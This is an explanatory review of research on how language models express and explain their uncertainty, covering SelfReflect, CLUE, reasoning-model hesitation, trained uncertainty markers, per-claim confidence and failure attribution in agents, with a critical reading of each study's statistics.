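The SelfReflect score can detect fairly subtle faults. Kirchhof and colleagues compared good summaries with ones that were accurate but left out some possibilities and details. SelfReflect gave the good summary the better score in 93% of pairs. When the same judge model directly rated how well each summary matched the samples, it rated the good one higher in only 47% of pairs, which is about chance. SelfReflect also agreed with the majority of five human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another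 (0.69 against 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Kirchhof and colleagues then tested different ways of getting 20 models to summarise their possible answers, using each model's plain answer as the baseline. The table shows six of the models, with scores multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Plain answer | Asked for all possible answers | Reasoned first, then summarised | Summarised 20 of its own samples |
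|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92 | 97 | 99 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | – | 105 | 90 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning model) | 93 | – | 96 | 85 |

Asking for a summary raised the scores of a few models, mostly small ones, by one or two points. For most of the larger models, the summary was a worse guide to the model's other answers than the plain answer, and having the model reason first usually made the summary worse still. None of the four reasoning models scored higher with a summary than with a plain answer.

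Summarising 20 samples beat the plain answer for every model except the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B. Each model wrote its own summary in this condition too, so the larger models could evidently describe a range of answers when given the samples, but they couldn't do so without them. Sampling and summarising took an average of 4.5 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 for a plain answer.

Part of the poor result probably comes from asking for all possible answers, which can lead a model to add some it would never otherwise have given. For 52% of the questions, Qwen2.5 14B gave the same answer every time, so the plain answer was already the best possible summary. Gemma 3 27B gave a single answer to 71% of the questions, the most of any model in the main comparison, and the request made its score 13 points worse. Only Gemma 3 4B's score got worse by more, at 16 points.

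Results from Qwen2.5 72B suggest that the instruction is only part of the problem. Kirchhof and colleagues sorted the questions they asked it by whether its samples contained one answer or several, and by whether the summary it wrote after reasoning contained one or several.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples contain one answer | 18% | 36% |
| Samples contain several | 7% | 39% |

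The summary listed several answers 67% of the time (36 out of 54) when the samples agreed and 85% of the time when they disagreed. Kirchhof and colleagues call sample agreement and the listing of several answers nearly independent. That is slightly too strong, but a reader learns little from such a list. In 48% of the cases where the summary offered several answers, the model would have given only one.

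An unfaithful list of candidate answers can still be useful. This model's reasoned summaries contained the right answer for 74.1% of questions, compared with 71.3% for its plain answers. A receiver able to check each candidate would gain a little from the list, even though it is weak evidence of which answers the model was undecided between.

SelfReflect measures whether a summary covers the model's alternative answers, which is not quite the same as whether it gives the cause of the model's doubt. If some answers to the *Dark Knight* question name Zimmer and others name Howard, a good summary has to mention both, and the reader can see the source of the doubt. If all 50 answers name Zimmer, the ideal summary names only Zimmer, and mentioning Howard would probably worsen the score even though it would tell the user about the ambiguity. The score also doesn't account for length, and Kirchhof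 and colleagues concede that pasting in all 50 samples would probably score best.

### Training models to describe their doubts

Sampling 20 answers each time would be unnecessary if a model could learn to write the summary directly. Tianyang Xu and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method called SaySelf. As Kirchhof and colleagues describe it, they sampled several answers from a model, had GPT-4 summarise them, and trained the model to produce such summaries itself. To evaluate the result they relied on ratings by a language model. SelfReflect's 47% came from a rating prompt modelled on theirs, so high ratings of this kind are weak evidence that a summary is complete. (The judge in that comparison was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.)

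Kirchhof and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their own score, training Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries of sampled answers. The model's summaries improved on the training questions but not on new ones, even those from the same set. It had apparently memorised what to write for particular questions. In experiments by Yax and colleagues, by contrast, trained confidence tracked a model's consistency even on unfamiliar subjects.

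A more modest aim is to train a model to word its answers as firmly as it should. To score this, researchers rate the decisiveness $D$ of the wording from 0 to 1 and compare it with the model's internal confidence $C$, often the share of sampled answers that agree:

$$F = 1 - |D - C|.$$

They then average $F$ evenly over the levels of confidence, so that the many high-confidence answers don't dominate. A model that never hedges has $D = 1$, so $F$ equals $C$, and its average over confidence levels from 0 to 1 is 0.5. A model that always hedged as heavily as possible would get the same score.

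Ordinary models start near this floor. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that without special instructions, models often didn't hedge at all, even when they were very uncertain, and scored about 0.5 or less. Asking them to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, but the best wording varied by model. Ulmer and colleagues analyzed five commercial models and found that the conversation and the subject area strongly influenced how the models expressed uncertainty. The relationship between words that strengthened or weakened a claim and the correctness of the answers ranged from a perfect match to the reverse.

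*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to hedge according to how much their own sampled answers varied. After a 13-billion-parameter model was trained on one set of factual questions, its hedges also broadly fitted its answers on two other sets. Models may therefore find it easier to learn how strongly to hedge than how to describe the alternatives, although the two training experiments used different models and methods.

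### Changing the input to test the reason

Fact-checking is convenient for studying reasons for doubt because they often lie in the evidence the model has just read. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) gave models a claim and two passages of evidence. The model had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or did neither, and explain what made it uncertain. The passages might conflict, for example if one reports that a vitamin helped patients and the other reports no effect. Sun and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty, $u(X)$, as the entropy of its probabilities for the three verdicts, given the input $X$.

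With ordinary prompting, the model was given three worked examples and asked to find the phrases in the claim and evidence that most affected its confidence. Sun and colleagues' method, CLUE, finds these phrases using an attention head, a component inside the model that controls how much each token draws on other tokens. CLUE selects the last-layer head that matters most to the verdict, identifies which words in one text that head links most strongly to words in another, and groups them into pairs of phrases. GPT-4o then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

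The three most important pairs go into the prompt, and the model bases its explanation on them. A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention toward the chosen phrases as it writes, by multiplying the weight on everything else by 0.01 in 100 attention heads.

To test the explanations, Sun and colleagues adapted an earlier method into a measure called Entropy-CCT (CCT stands for correlational counterfactual test). They insert a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb, and run the model again. For each altered input $X'$ they record the change in uncertainty, $\Delta u = |u(X) - u(X')|$, and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. If explanations are faithful, they should mention words that changed the uncertainty a lot more often than words that barely affected it. The measure is the correlation

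$$r = \frac{\overline{\Delta u}_{\text{mentioned}} - \overline{\Delta u}_{\text{not mentioned}}}{\text{SD}(\Delta u)}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where the bars denote averages, SD is the standard deviation over all the insertions and $p$ is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. Suppose explanations mention 20 of 100 inserted words. Those 20 changed the entropy by 0.06 on average, the other 80 changed it by 0.05, and the standard deviation is 0.05. The correlation is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

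Sun and colleagues used 600 inputs from each of two datasets, HealthVer (health claims) and DRUID (claims with evidence from various websites). They tested 12 insertions per input, so each entry in the table is based on 7,200 tests.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary prompting | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
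| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With ordinary prompting, all six correlations were negative, so the explanations tended to mention influential words less often than other words. CLUE made all six slightly positive.

Even the best correlation, 0.102, means that whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for about 1% of the variation in how much the word changed the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues suggest reading each 0.01 as one percentage point in how often explanations mention influential words. That holds if explanations mention about half of the inserted words. If they mention only 10%, a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to mentioning roughly 13% of the more influential half and 7% of the less influential half. This difference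 is detectable across thousands of explanations but would be little help to someone reading one.

The tests also overstate statistical significance, because they treat the 7,200 insertions as independent even though every 12 of them share an input. If each input counted as one observation, the three DRUID results for CLUE with steering would still be significant (p-values between about 0.01 and 0.02), but the three HealthVer results would be indistinguishable from zero. The negative correlations for OLMo and Gemma under ordinary prompting would also remain significant.

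### What an inserted word can reveal

A random adjective usually has nothing to do with the claim. If adding "purple" before "trial" changes the model's uncertainty, the model is sensitive to odd wording. That influence is real, but it is rarely the one a fact-checker wants to know about. An explanation that correctly describes the conflict between two trials could still count as missing the influence because it doesn't repeat "purple", while one that mentions the "purple trial" without connecting it to the doubt could count as a success.

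Entropy-CCT also counts a word that makes the model more certain the same as one that makes it less certain. It is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement, since any explanation connected with the model's uncertainty should score above zero. A more direct test would remove the conflict that the explanation describes, for example by replacing one of two conflicting passages with one that agrees with the other, and check whether the uncertainty falls.

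Ordinary explanations sometimes meet the minimum requirement. When Sun and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B three passages from HealthVer instead of two, ordinary prompting scored 0.08 and CLUE with steering scored 0.13. With two passages, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model of the same size, scored 0.12 with ordinary prompting and 0.18 with CLUE and steering. The negative results may therefore apply only to non-reasoning models that have little evidence to discuss, though each follow-up covers only one model and one dataset.

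Putting the right phrases into the prompt doesn't guarantee that the explanation will use them. On HealthVer, Qwen2.5-14B with steering mentioned 44% of the phrase pairs it received, and 53% of the pairs it mentioned weren't among those supplied. The supplied pairs can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues checked 150 pairs by hand and found that 35 contained a fragment such as "D" for "vitamin D". GPT-4o had mislabelled 21 of the pairs, and 13 of those mistakes ended up in the explanations, so an explanation can quote the evidence precisely and still misdescribe how the passages relate.

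CLUE and SelfReflect measure different things, but in both, explanations improved when a program first collected evidence about the model's doubt and then gave it to the model to put into words. Written text can evidently convey that information, but the models are much better at reporting evidence they are given than at finding it by introspection.

### What readers can judge

Sun and colleagues also asked 12 people to rank explanations for 40 claims. Each person saw three explanations of the same verdict, all written by Qwen2.5-14B: one from ordinary prompting and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. A CLUE explanation ranked first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Random ranking would have put a CLUE explanation first about 67% of the time, because two of the three came from CLUE. Sun and colleagues nevertheless present the results as a clear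 preference for CLUE, about two to one.

The average ranks for overall quality (1 is best) were almost equal, at 1.97 for ordinary prompting, 1.91 for CLUE and 1.93 for CLUE with steering. The raters barely agreed about helpfulness. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement), was between 0.003 and 0.079 in the four groups of ratings.

The study gives little reason to think that people prefer CLUE's explanations, but it suggests that they can't recognise a faithful explanation by reading it. On DRUID, the correlation for this model was −0.080 with ordinary prompting and 0.102 with steering, yet the overall rankings hardly differed. This is to be expected, because the raters saw the claim, evidence, verdict and a certainty figure, but not which words had affected the model's uncertainty.

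### Hesitation in long reasoning

The reasoning model's better Entropy-CCT scores suggest that doubt might be easier to read in a model's reasoning than in an explanation written afterwards. Reasoning models write thousands of words before they answer, often including remarks such as "wait, let me check that", which seem to record doubt at the step where it arose.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisively models word each reasoning step ($D$) with their internal confidence ($C$). It used the same formula as for single answers, $F = 1 - |D - C|$. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the wording, and internal confidence was estimated in three ways. DeepConf uses the probabilities of the tokens in the step. RCC combines token probabilities with hidden states and carries doubt forward from earlier steps. The third method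 restarts the model ten times from just before the step and counts how many continuations are consistent with the original.

The three estimates differed considerably on the same reasoning. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisive wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with the restarts. For individual steps, the correlations were 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with RCC and 0.16 with the restarts. Gani and colleagues point out that DeepConf follows the surface form of the text most closely. Hesitant wording therefore seems to go with less predictable text more than with steps the model would take differently on another attempt. Those steps matter more to a receiver looking for a weak point.

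Models can also learn to sound hesitant without becoming less confident. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions further trained on long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The figures below are for SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Model | Decisiveness of wording | DeepConf | RCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
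| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Llama's wording became far more hesitant, while both estimates of its confidence rose slightly. For Qwen, DeepConf fell, but much less than decisiveness. The models probably learned DeepSeek-R1's self-questioning wording along with its way of solving problems. Because this training is imitation, the result may not apply to models that develop their reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning.

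The faithfulness scores should be read with some caution. DeepConf has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1 to make it comparable with decisiveness. A different divisor would change the gap between the two. The rank correlations depend much less on this choice, and on any reasonable scale, decisiveness and confidence change by very different amounts after training.

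Some prompts had made ordinary models hedge more faithfully. With the reasoning models, the same prompts improved the accuracy of the answers but left the faithfulness of the wording almost unchanged. Earlier research that Gani and colleagues review also found that visible reasoning is often only weakly connected to the process that produces the answer. So even a remark that reflects real doubt may be about a step the answer didn't depend on.

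## Reporting doubt by step, by claim and by cause

A single confidence number doesn't show where to look for a problem, and a free-form explanation often points to the wrong place. Researchers have therefore tried more structured reports that attach doubt to a step in the reasoning, a claim in a long answer or a possible cause. These reports often predict errors fairly well, but there is much less evidence that they point to the right place.

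### Doubt voiced during reasoning

The hesitant remarks of reasoning models seem to help the models themselves, though they may be weak evidence of where an answer went wrong. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, used GPT-5 to look for mathematics solutions in which a model took a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right answer. Six models without special reasoning training corrected themselves this way in fewer than 1% of their solutions, mostly after a visible contradiction. Four reasoning models did so more than 600 times each, and in 22–35% of those cases nothing had visibly gone wrong.

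Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model writes its doubt down. A model generates each token from the text so far, so they argue that an unwritten internal doubt about a step can't affect what follows. Once the model writes "Wait, is that correct?", it can use that doubt in later steps.

They support this with a short proof. Let $H_0$ be the entropy of the model's initial beliefs about the answer. Suppose that, as long as the entropy is above some level $\eta$, the model voices doubt with probability at least $\rho$ at each step, and that each expression of doubt lowers the entropy by at least $\delta$. The expected number of steps needed to reach $\eta$ is then at most

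$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}.$$

If a model starts with 2 bits of entropy, has a 5% chance of voicing doubt at each step, and loses 0.1 bits each time it does, it takes 300 steps on average to reach a target of 0.5 bits. But this calculation assumes that voicing doubt always helps, which is the point in dispute. Low entropy also shows only that the model is sure of its beliefs, which may still be wrong.

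Doubt that a model doesn't write down can still affect its output, because the model uses the hidden states of earlier tokens as well as the latest word. For example, the judgement that Gemma 3 stored beside its answer influenced the confidence it stated later. Writing a doubt down may still make it easier to act on.

The experimental evidence is better. Kim and colleagues cut off failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models between 20% and 90% of the way through, inserted a short expression of doubt and let the model continue. About 15% of the solutions then reached the right answer. Without the insertion, restarting at the 90% point recovered almost none. They tried this only on failed solutions, so it isn't clear how many correct solutions the same insertion would make wrong.

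The inserted remark helped even though it didn't identify what was wrong, so a receiver can't assume that the sentence before "wait" contains the error. On average, only 24.4% of the doubts that reasoning models raised without a visible error came in solutions that had gone wrong. A needless check adds some text to a model's output, but a person who followed up each of these doubts would waste about three checks in four.

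Training a model to leave out its doubts can make it much less accurate. Kim and colleagues trained models on 800 correct solutions that the models had written under an instruction not to express doubt. After this training, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 13 of 30 problems (43.3%) from a mathematics competition, down from 24 (80.0%). The instruction may also have discouraged checking, so the missing expressions of doubt may not themselves have caused the drop.

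### A trained marker for doubtful steps

Developers can also train a model to flag its doubts. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions. One states its confidence after answering. The other writes `<uncertain>` during its reasoning when it is unsure of a fact.

The confidence version gives a reward of $2c-c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. This is the same as the RLCR reward, because $1-(c-1)^2 = 2c-c^2$, so the model again does best by stating its true chance of being right. In Guo and colleagues' simplified account, a training update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ is now the size of the update. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence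 and −0.04 at 20%, so the update makes confident errors rarer relative to cautious ones.

The training greatly reduced overconfidence. Average stated confidence fell from 86.9% to 40.3%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, 88.6% of wrong answers had a confidence above 70%, and afterwards only 3.9% did. ECE ended at 0.049. (The starting value in the paper, 0.383, must be too low, since ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 52 points.)

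Guo and colleagues call errors made with a stated confidence above 50% "epistemic" and the rest "aleatoric". These terms normally describe the source of a doubt, but here they only sort errors by stated confidence, so they don't show that the model can tell a missing fact from an ambiguous question.

In the marker version, the reward depends on whether the answer is right and whether the marker appears, with a small deduction if the model uses the marker more than twice.

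| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is $5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$ without the marker and $3.5p$ with it. The marker therefore raises the expected score when $p$ is below 57%, assuming that writing it doesn't change the answer. In effect, the marker is a two-value confidence scale.

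An earlier version of the reward, with values of 5, 1, 0 and −1, put this threshold at 20%. The final version raised the threshold and, as expected, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 61% to 76%. But the marker became less selective, with the gap between how often it appeared on wrong and on right answers shrinking from 45 to 40 percentage points.

The marker's usefulness also varied a good deal between question sets. The table gives rates worked out from the paper's results.

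| Question set | Wrong answers with a marker | Right answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 74% | 17% |
| TriviaQA | 72% | 23% |
| HotpotQA | 82% | 42% |
| Natural Questions | 67% | 42% |
| MuSiQue | 95% | 85% |

On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the model got 6.6% right and marked nearly everything. That is reasonable when answers are likely to be wrong, but it doesn't help a receiver find the few right ones.

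The reward takes into account whether the marker appears in the response, but not where, so a marker in the first sentence gets the same reward as one at the faulty step. Any skill in placing it must come from the prompt or from the example responses used before reinforcement learning. The first marker appeared at all stages of the responses, not just near the end, but Guo and colleagues scored it against the final answer rather than the step that went wrong.

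They also used both versions to decide when to search for evidence. The model first answered without help. It could then retrieve documents once, and if it did, it answered again. The test covered 500 questions from each of the five sets.

| Method | Answers matching the key exactly | Questions with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 25.9% | 0% |
| Always retrieve | 28.4% | 100% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier method for choosing when to retrieve | 32.7% | 76.8% |
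| Trained confidence | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Trained marker | 40.9% | 61.4% |

Retrieving selectively makes sense here, because always retrieving lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 54.8% to 43.0%. But training may also have made the models better at using the documents. A fairer test would have had the trained models retrieve for every question, or for the same number of questions chosen at random. The procedure also doesn't use the marker's supposed advantage, since retrieval begins only after the first answer is complete. In these results, the marker did about as well as a confidence number but required more searches.

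The two kinds of training changed the model's weights by similar amounts but affected its hidden states and output probabilities differently. Guo and colleagues compared each trained version with the original using centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange their hidden states (1 means identically). For the confidence version, similarity stayed close to 1 in every layer, and output probabilities changed mostly at the confidence digits. For the marker version, similarity fell through the later layers, and the probabilities of the words around the marker changed too.

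Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence training sharpens a signal the model already had, while marker training builds a new internal state. The first conclusion fits the evidence that a model forms its judgement before it writes the number. The second may simply reflect that interrupting a sentence with a new symbol is a bigger change than choosing a different digit where the model would have written one anyway.

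### Confidence for each claim or field

A long answer can be right about a composer's birthplace and wrong about the year, so one confidence score for the whole answer isn't much use. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. GPT-4o graded the sentences against Wikipedia pages or search results. The reward was highest when the confidence matched the grade, and a logarithmic penalty was especially large for confident errors.

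As with short answers, a logarithmic penalty could lead a model to write obviously false sentences and rate them 0. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained models' answers stayed as long and accurate as before, so this apparently didn't happen.

On biographies, which weren't in the training data, the rank correlation between the Llama model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.11 when the model was only prompted for its confidence. Training raised it to 0.66. A method that samples several answers and checks each sentence against them reached 0.64, but took about 20 times as long. The trained confidence was also much better calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09 against 0.20 for sampling.

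In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) assign confidence to single claims instead of sentences. Their model reasons about the question, lists the claims it could make, gives each a confidence, and drops those below a threshold. It then writes the answer from the rest.

Rewarding accuracy and calibration together worked badly. As training made more of the claims right, high confidence became safe for all of them, and about 95% of the scores ended up above 0.9. Reinforcement learning also compares whole responses, which contain different claims, so the reward depended mostly on which claims were right and very little on how well the confidence matched them. Liu and Wang therefore trained confidence separately, on pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidence. They then trained for accuracy while leaving the confidence tokens out of the update.

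The resulting confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 on two general benchmarks, compared with 0.54 and 0.59 for the original model's token probabilities. On biographies it had an AUROC of 0.68, slightly below the original's 0.69. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good result on biographies to uniformly low confidence on a hard task. That could explain good calibration but not a higher AUROC.

Even these moderate figures can overstate how well confidence picks out the false claims in a particular answer. Suppose a model writes ten claims about a famous person, nine of them right, and ten about an obscure one, three of them right. It gives every claim about the famous person 90% confidence and every claim about the obscure one 30%. Over all 20 claims, its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.81, because the confidence separates the more reliable biography from the less reliable one.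 Within each biography the AUROC is 0.5, because all the claims have the same confidence, so the reader can't use it to tell which ones are false.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found a similar loss of detail. Confidence signals ranked whole lines of an answer fairly well but ranked the individual facts within them poorly, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models.

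Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report better results in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked a DeepSeek model for 100 biographical claims with a confidence for each. Average confidence was 92% on the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% on those it contradicted, with an AUROC of 0.88. But these figures rest on only five contradicted claims, one of which had a confidence of at least 90%.

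In their audit, Meyer and colleagues overturned by hand 15 of the 20 "contradicted" labels that an automatic checker had assigned. The larger studies also rely on automatic checkers, though not the same one. If these checkers make similar mistakes, some of the confident "errors" in those studies are correct claims.

Programs that extract data from documents need a confidence score for each field, such as the total or due date on an invoice, so that a person can check the doubtful ones. One prompt in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) asks a model to argue why each value might be wrong before scoring it from 0 to 100. This pairs every score with a reason, but because the prompt asks for an objection to every value, the model will also object to correct ones.

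In *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), stated confidence for fields reached an AUC (presumably the same measure as AUROC) of 0.692, and token probabilities did about as well. Many of the errors came from unreadable scans or text that an earlier program had garbled. A model that copies a garbled total correctly has no basis for reporting low confidence in the copying. The receiver would need to know how good the scan was, which is information the model may never have had.

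### Separating an unclear request from a difficult action

An agent can also report doubts by cause. Matsnev's agents, which score the incompleteness of the request separately from their confidence in the action, follow the same procedure at every step:

1. The model reads the goal, the current situation and the history, and writes its reasoning.
2. It rates its doubt about the request from 0 to 1 and explains the rating. A 0 means that the user gave every detail, 0.5 that the user probably has a preference they didn't mention, and 1 that critical details are missing.
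3. It chooses an action, states its confidence that the action will help, and explains that too.
4. If the doubt about the request is 0.5 or more, the agent asks for clarification instead of acting.
5. Both scores and both explanations go into the history for the next step.

The request comes first so that the agent considers whether it knows enough before it commits to an action.

Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete. The incomplete shopping requests gave the type of product and the price but left out details such as colour or material. The incomplete household requests left out either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about an incomplete task received the full request and continued the task.

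The comparison agents gave a single confidence score and either discarded it after each step or kept it in memory with its explanation. The table shows F1 for asking on the household tasks and the share of tasks completed.

| Model | F1, single score | F1, single score in memory | F1, two scores | Tasks completed, single score | Tasks completed, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 36% | 46% |
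| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 54% | 23% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 65% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 24% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 27% | 28% |

Average F1 was 0.68 with two scores, 73% higher than with a single score and 36% higher than with a single score in memory. But when half the tasks are incomplete, an agent that always asks gets an F1 of 0.67, because it never misses an incomplete task and is right half the time it asks. The improvement in accuracy, which is more informative here, was real but smaller. Agents with two scores correctly chose whether to ask on 68% of household tasks, compared with 58% for a single score and 63% for a single score in memory.

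On the shopping tasks, using two scores raised F1 for every model, from an average of 0.18 to 0.46, but this is still well below the F1 of an agent that always asks. Agents with two scores chose correctly whether to ask 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Agents with a single score did so 32% of the time, so they must have asked more often about complete requests than incomplete ones. This may be because a bare request for a shirt is easy to satisfy, while a detailed one often has no exact match in the shop. If so, the agents were mistaking a hard task for an incomplete request, which the second score is meant to prevent. In the earlier payoff illustration, following a report that was right this rarely would have been worse than ignoring it.

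The same score also means different things when different models report it. On the household tasks, raising the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88, because that model had been asking too often. For GPT-5.1, the same change cut F1 from 0.64 to 0.07. A receiver would have to set the threshold separately for each model.

The average loss in completed tasks was small, but some individual losses were large. DeepSeek completed less than half as many household tasks with two scores as with one, and GPT-5.1 fell from 24.5% to 13.6% on shopping tasks. Each result comes from a single run of about 100 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

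Matsnev describes the method as on par with the others at detecting failed tasks, but the full results for the ordinary household tasks are less favorable. When AUROC was calculated from the confidence stated at the last step, it was lower with two scores than with a single score for four of the five models, and the average fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Agents that kept a single score in memory also averaged 0.73, so the loss may come from showing agents their earlier confidence rather than from the second score. On ordinary shopping tasks, all three methods averaged between 0.82 and 0.85.

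Combining the confidence from many steps into one number can also give a misleadingly good result. For GPT-5.1 on household tasks, multiplying the scores together detected failures with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. When Matsnev replaced the scores with random numbers, AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs were longer, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product whatever they mean. (The paper's formula also takes a root that should remove most of this effect, so the calculation probably used the plain product.)

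### Finding the faulty step afterwards

If an agent doesn't report where it was unsure, someone can try to work out from the log where it went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this task, failure attribution, as finding the earliest step whose error caused a run to fail. Step accuracy is how often a method picks exactly that step. Agent accuracy is how often it picks any step taken by the right agent, which is easier because one agent may act many times in a run.

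The best-known test is Who&When, which a team led by Shaokun Zhang released in 2025. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs by multi-agent systems, and experts discussed each log until they agreed on the responsible agent and step. The team also introduced three ways of using a language model to find the step: reading the whole log at once, judging one step after another, or repeatedly deciding which half of the log contains the error.

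Agreement among experts doesn't prove that a step caused the failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the causes are known in a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, because its developers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures. But inserted errors may be easier to notice than those agents make themselves, so good results on them may not carry over to real logs.

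Real logs often contain more than one error. *CatchBench* (2026) describes another dataset, TRAIL, in which 148 runs contain 841 errors, almost six per run. The paper also points out that a run can contain poor steps besides the one marked as decisive. A method that names one of these other steps counts as wrong, although fixing that step might also help.

Some studies therefore accept near misses. *DeFA* (2026) also counts answers within one or three steps of the marked step, and some of its runs have several acceptable answers. This is reasonable if a person will read the surrounding steps anyway, but it raises the score for guessing. In a run of 20 steps, a random guess finds the exact step 5% of the time and lands within three steps of it 32% of the time.

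Methods for this task don't have to rely on written reports. For example, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) computes a reward for every step and picks the step with the lowest reward. Such methods can still be poor at locating errors, as hidden-state probes were in the mathematics experiments by Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues.

Failure attribution also begins when the run is known to have failed and can be examined in full, whereas a receiver has to decide whether to trust a result before anyone knows how it turned out. And the fragile point may be in a run that succeeds. If the answer key for the *Dark Knight* question lists "Germany", the agent's choice of Zimmer over Howard won't appear in a collection of failures.

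Researchers could still use the labelled logs to run the test that the trained marker lacks. They could have agents mark their doubts as they work, then check whether the marks in failed runs fall on the decisive step more often than expected by chance.

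## Stated confidence and explanations compared with other signals

Shi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of ways to convey a model's doubt. They attached a number, a text or hidden states to the model's answers and measured how well a receiver could tell which questions the model had been unsure of. Hidden states worked best, text came second and the number was far behind. This ranking covers only how well each signal shows that the model was unsure. But when researchers compare signals by how well they predict wrong answers, the best signal depends on the model, the task and even how they read the signal.

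### The carrier experiment

The sender was Qwen-1.5B, a very small open model, and the questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several sources. The model had to write a web-search query, read the titles and snippets that came back, and answer from them. The experiment had four steps:

1. Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning.
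2. They computed the semantic entropy of the groups and labelled each question as high or low in uncertainty.
3. They gave a predictor the model's final answer, either alone or with one of the three carriers.
4. The predictor used what it received to guess the label.

AUROC here measures how well the predictor ranked uncertain questions above stable ones, not right answers above wrong ones. The last column gives each carrier's share of the AUROC gain from hidden states.

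| Handed to the predictor | AUROC | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 | 0% |
| Answer and number | 0.667 | 0.767 | 19% |
| Answer and text | 0.785 | 0.792 | 65% |
| Answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 0.893 | 100% |

The written explanation did fairly well for a human-readable signal. It did far better than the stated confidence number on AUROC, but only 2.5 points better on accuracy.

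Because of the labels, these scores give an explanation that names the wrong problem as much credit as one that names the right problem, as the usual confidence scores do. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about which signal reveals the fragile point, even though revealing that point is the main advantage the paper claims for hidden states.

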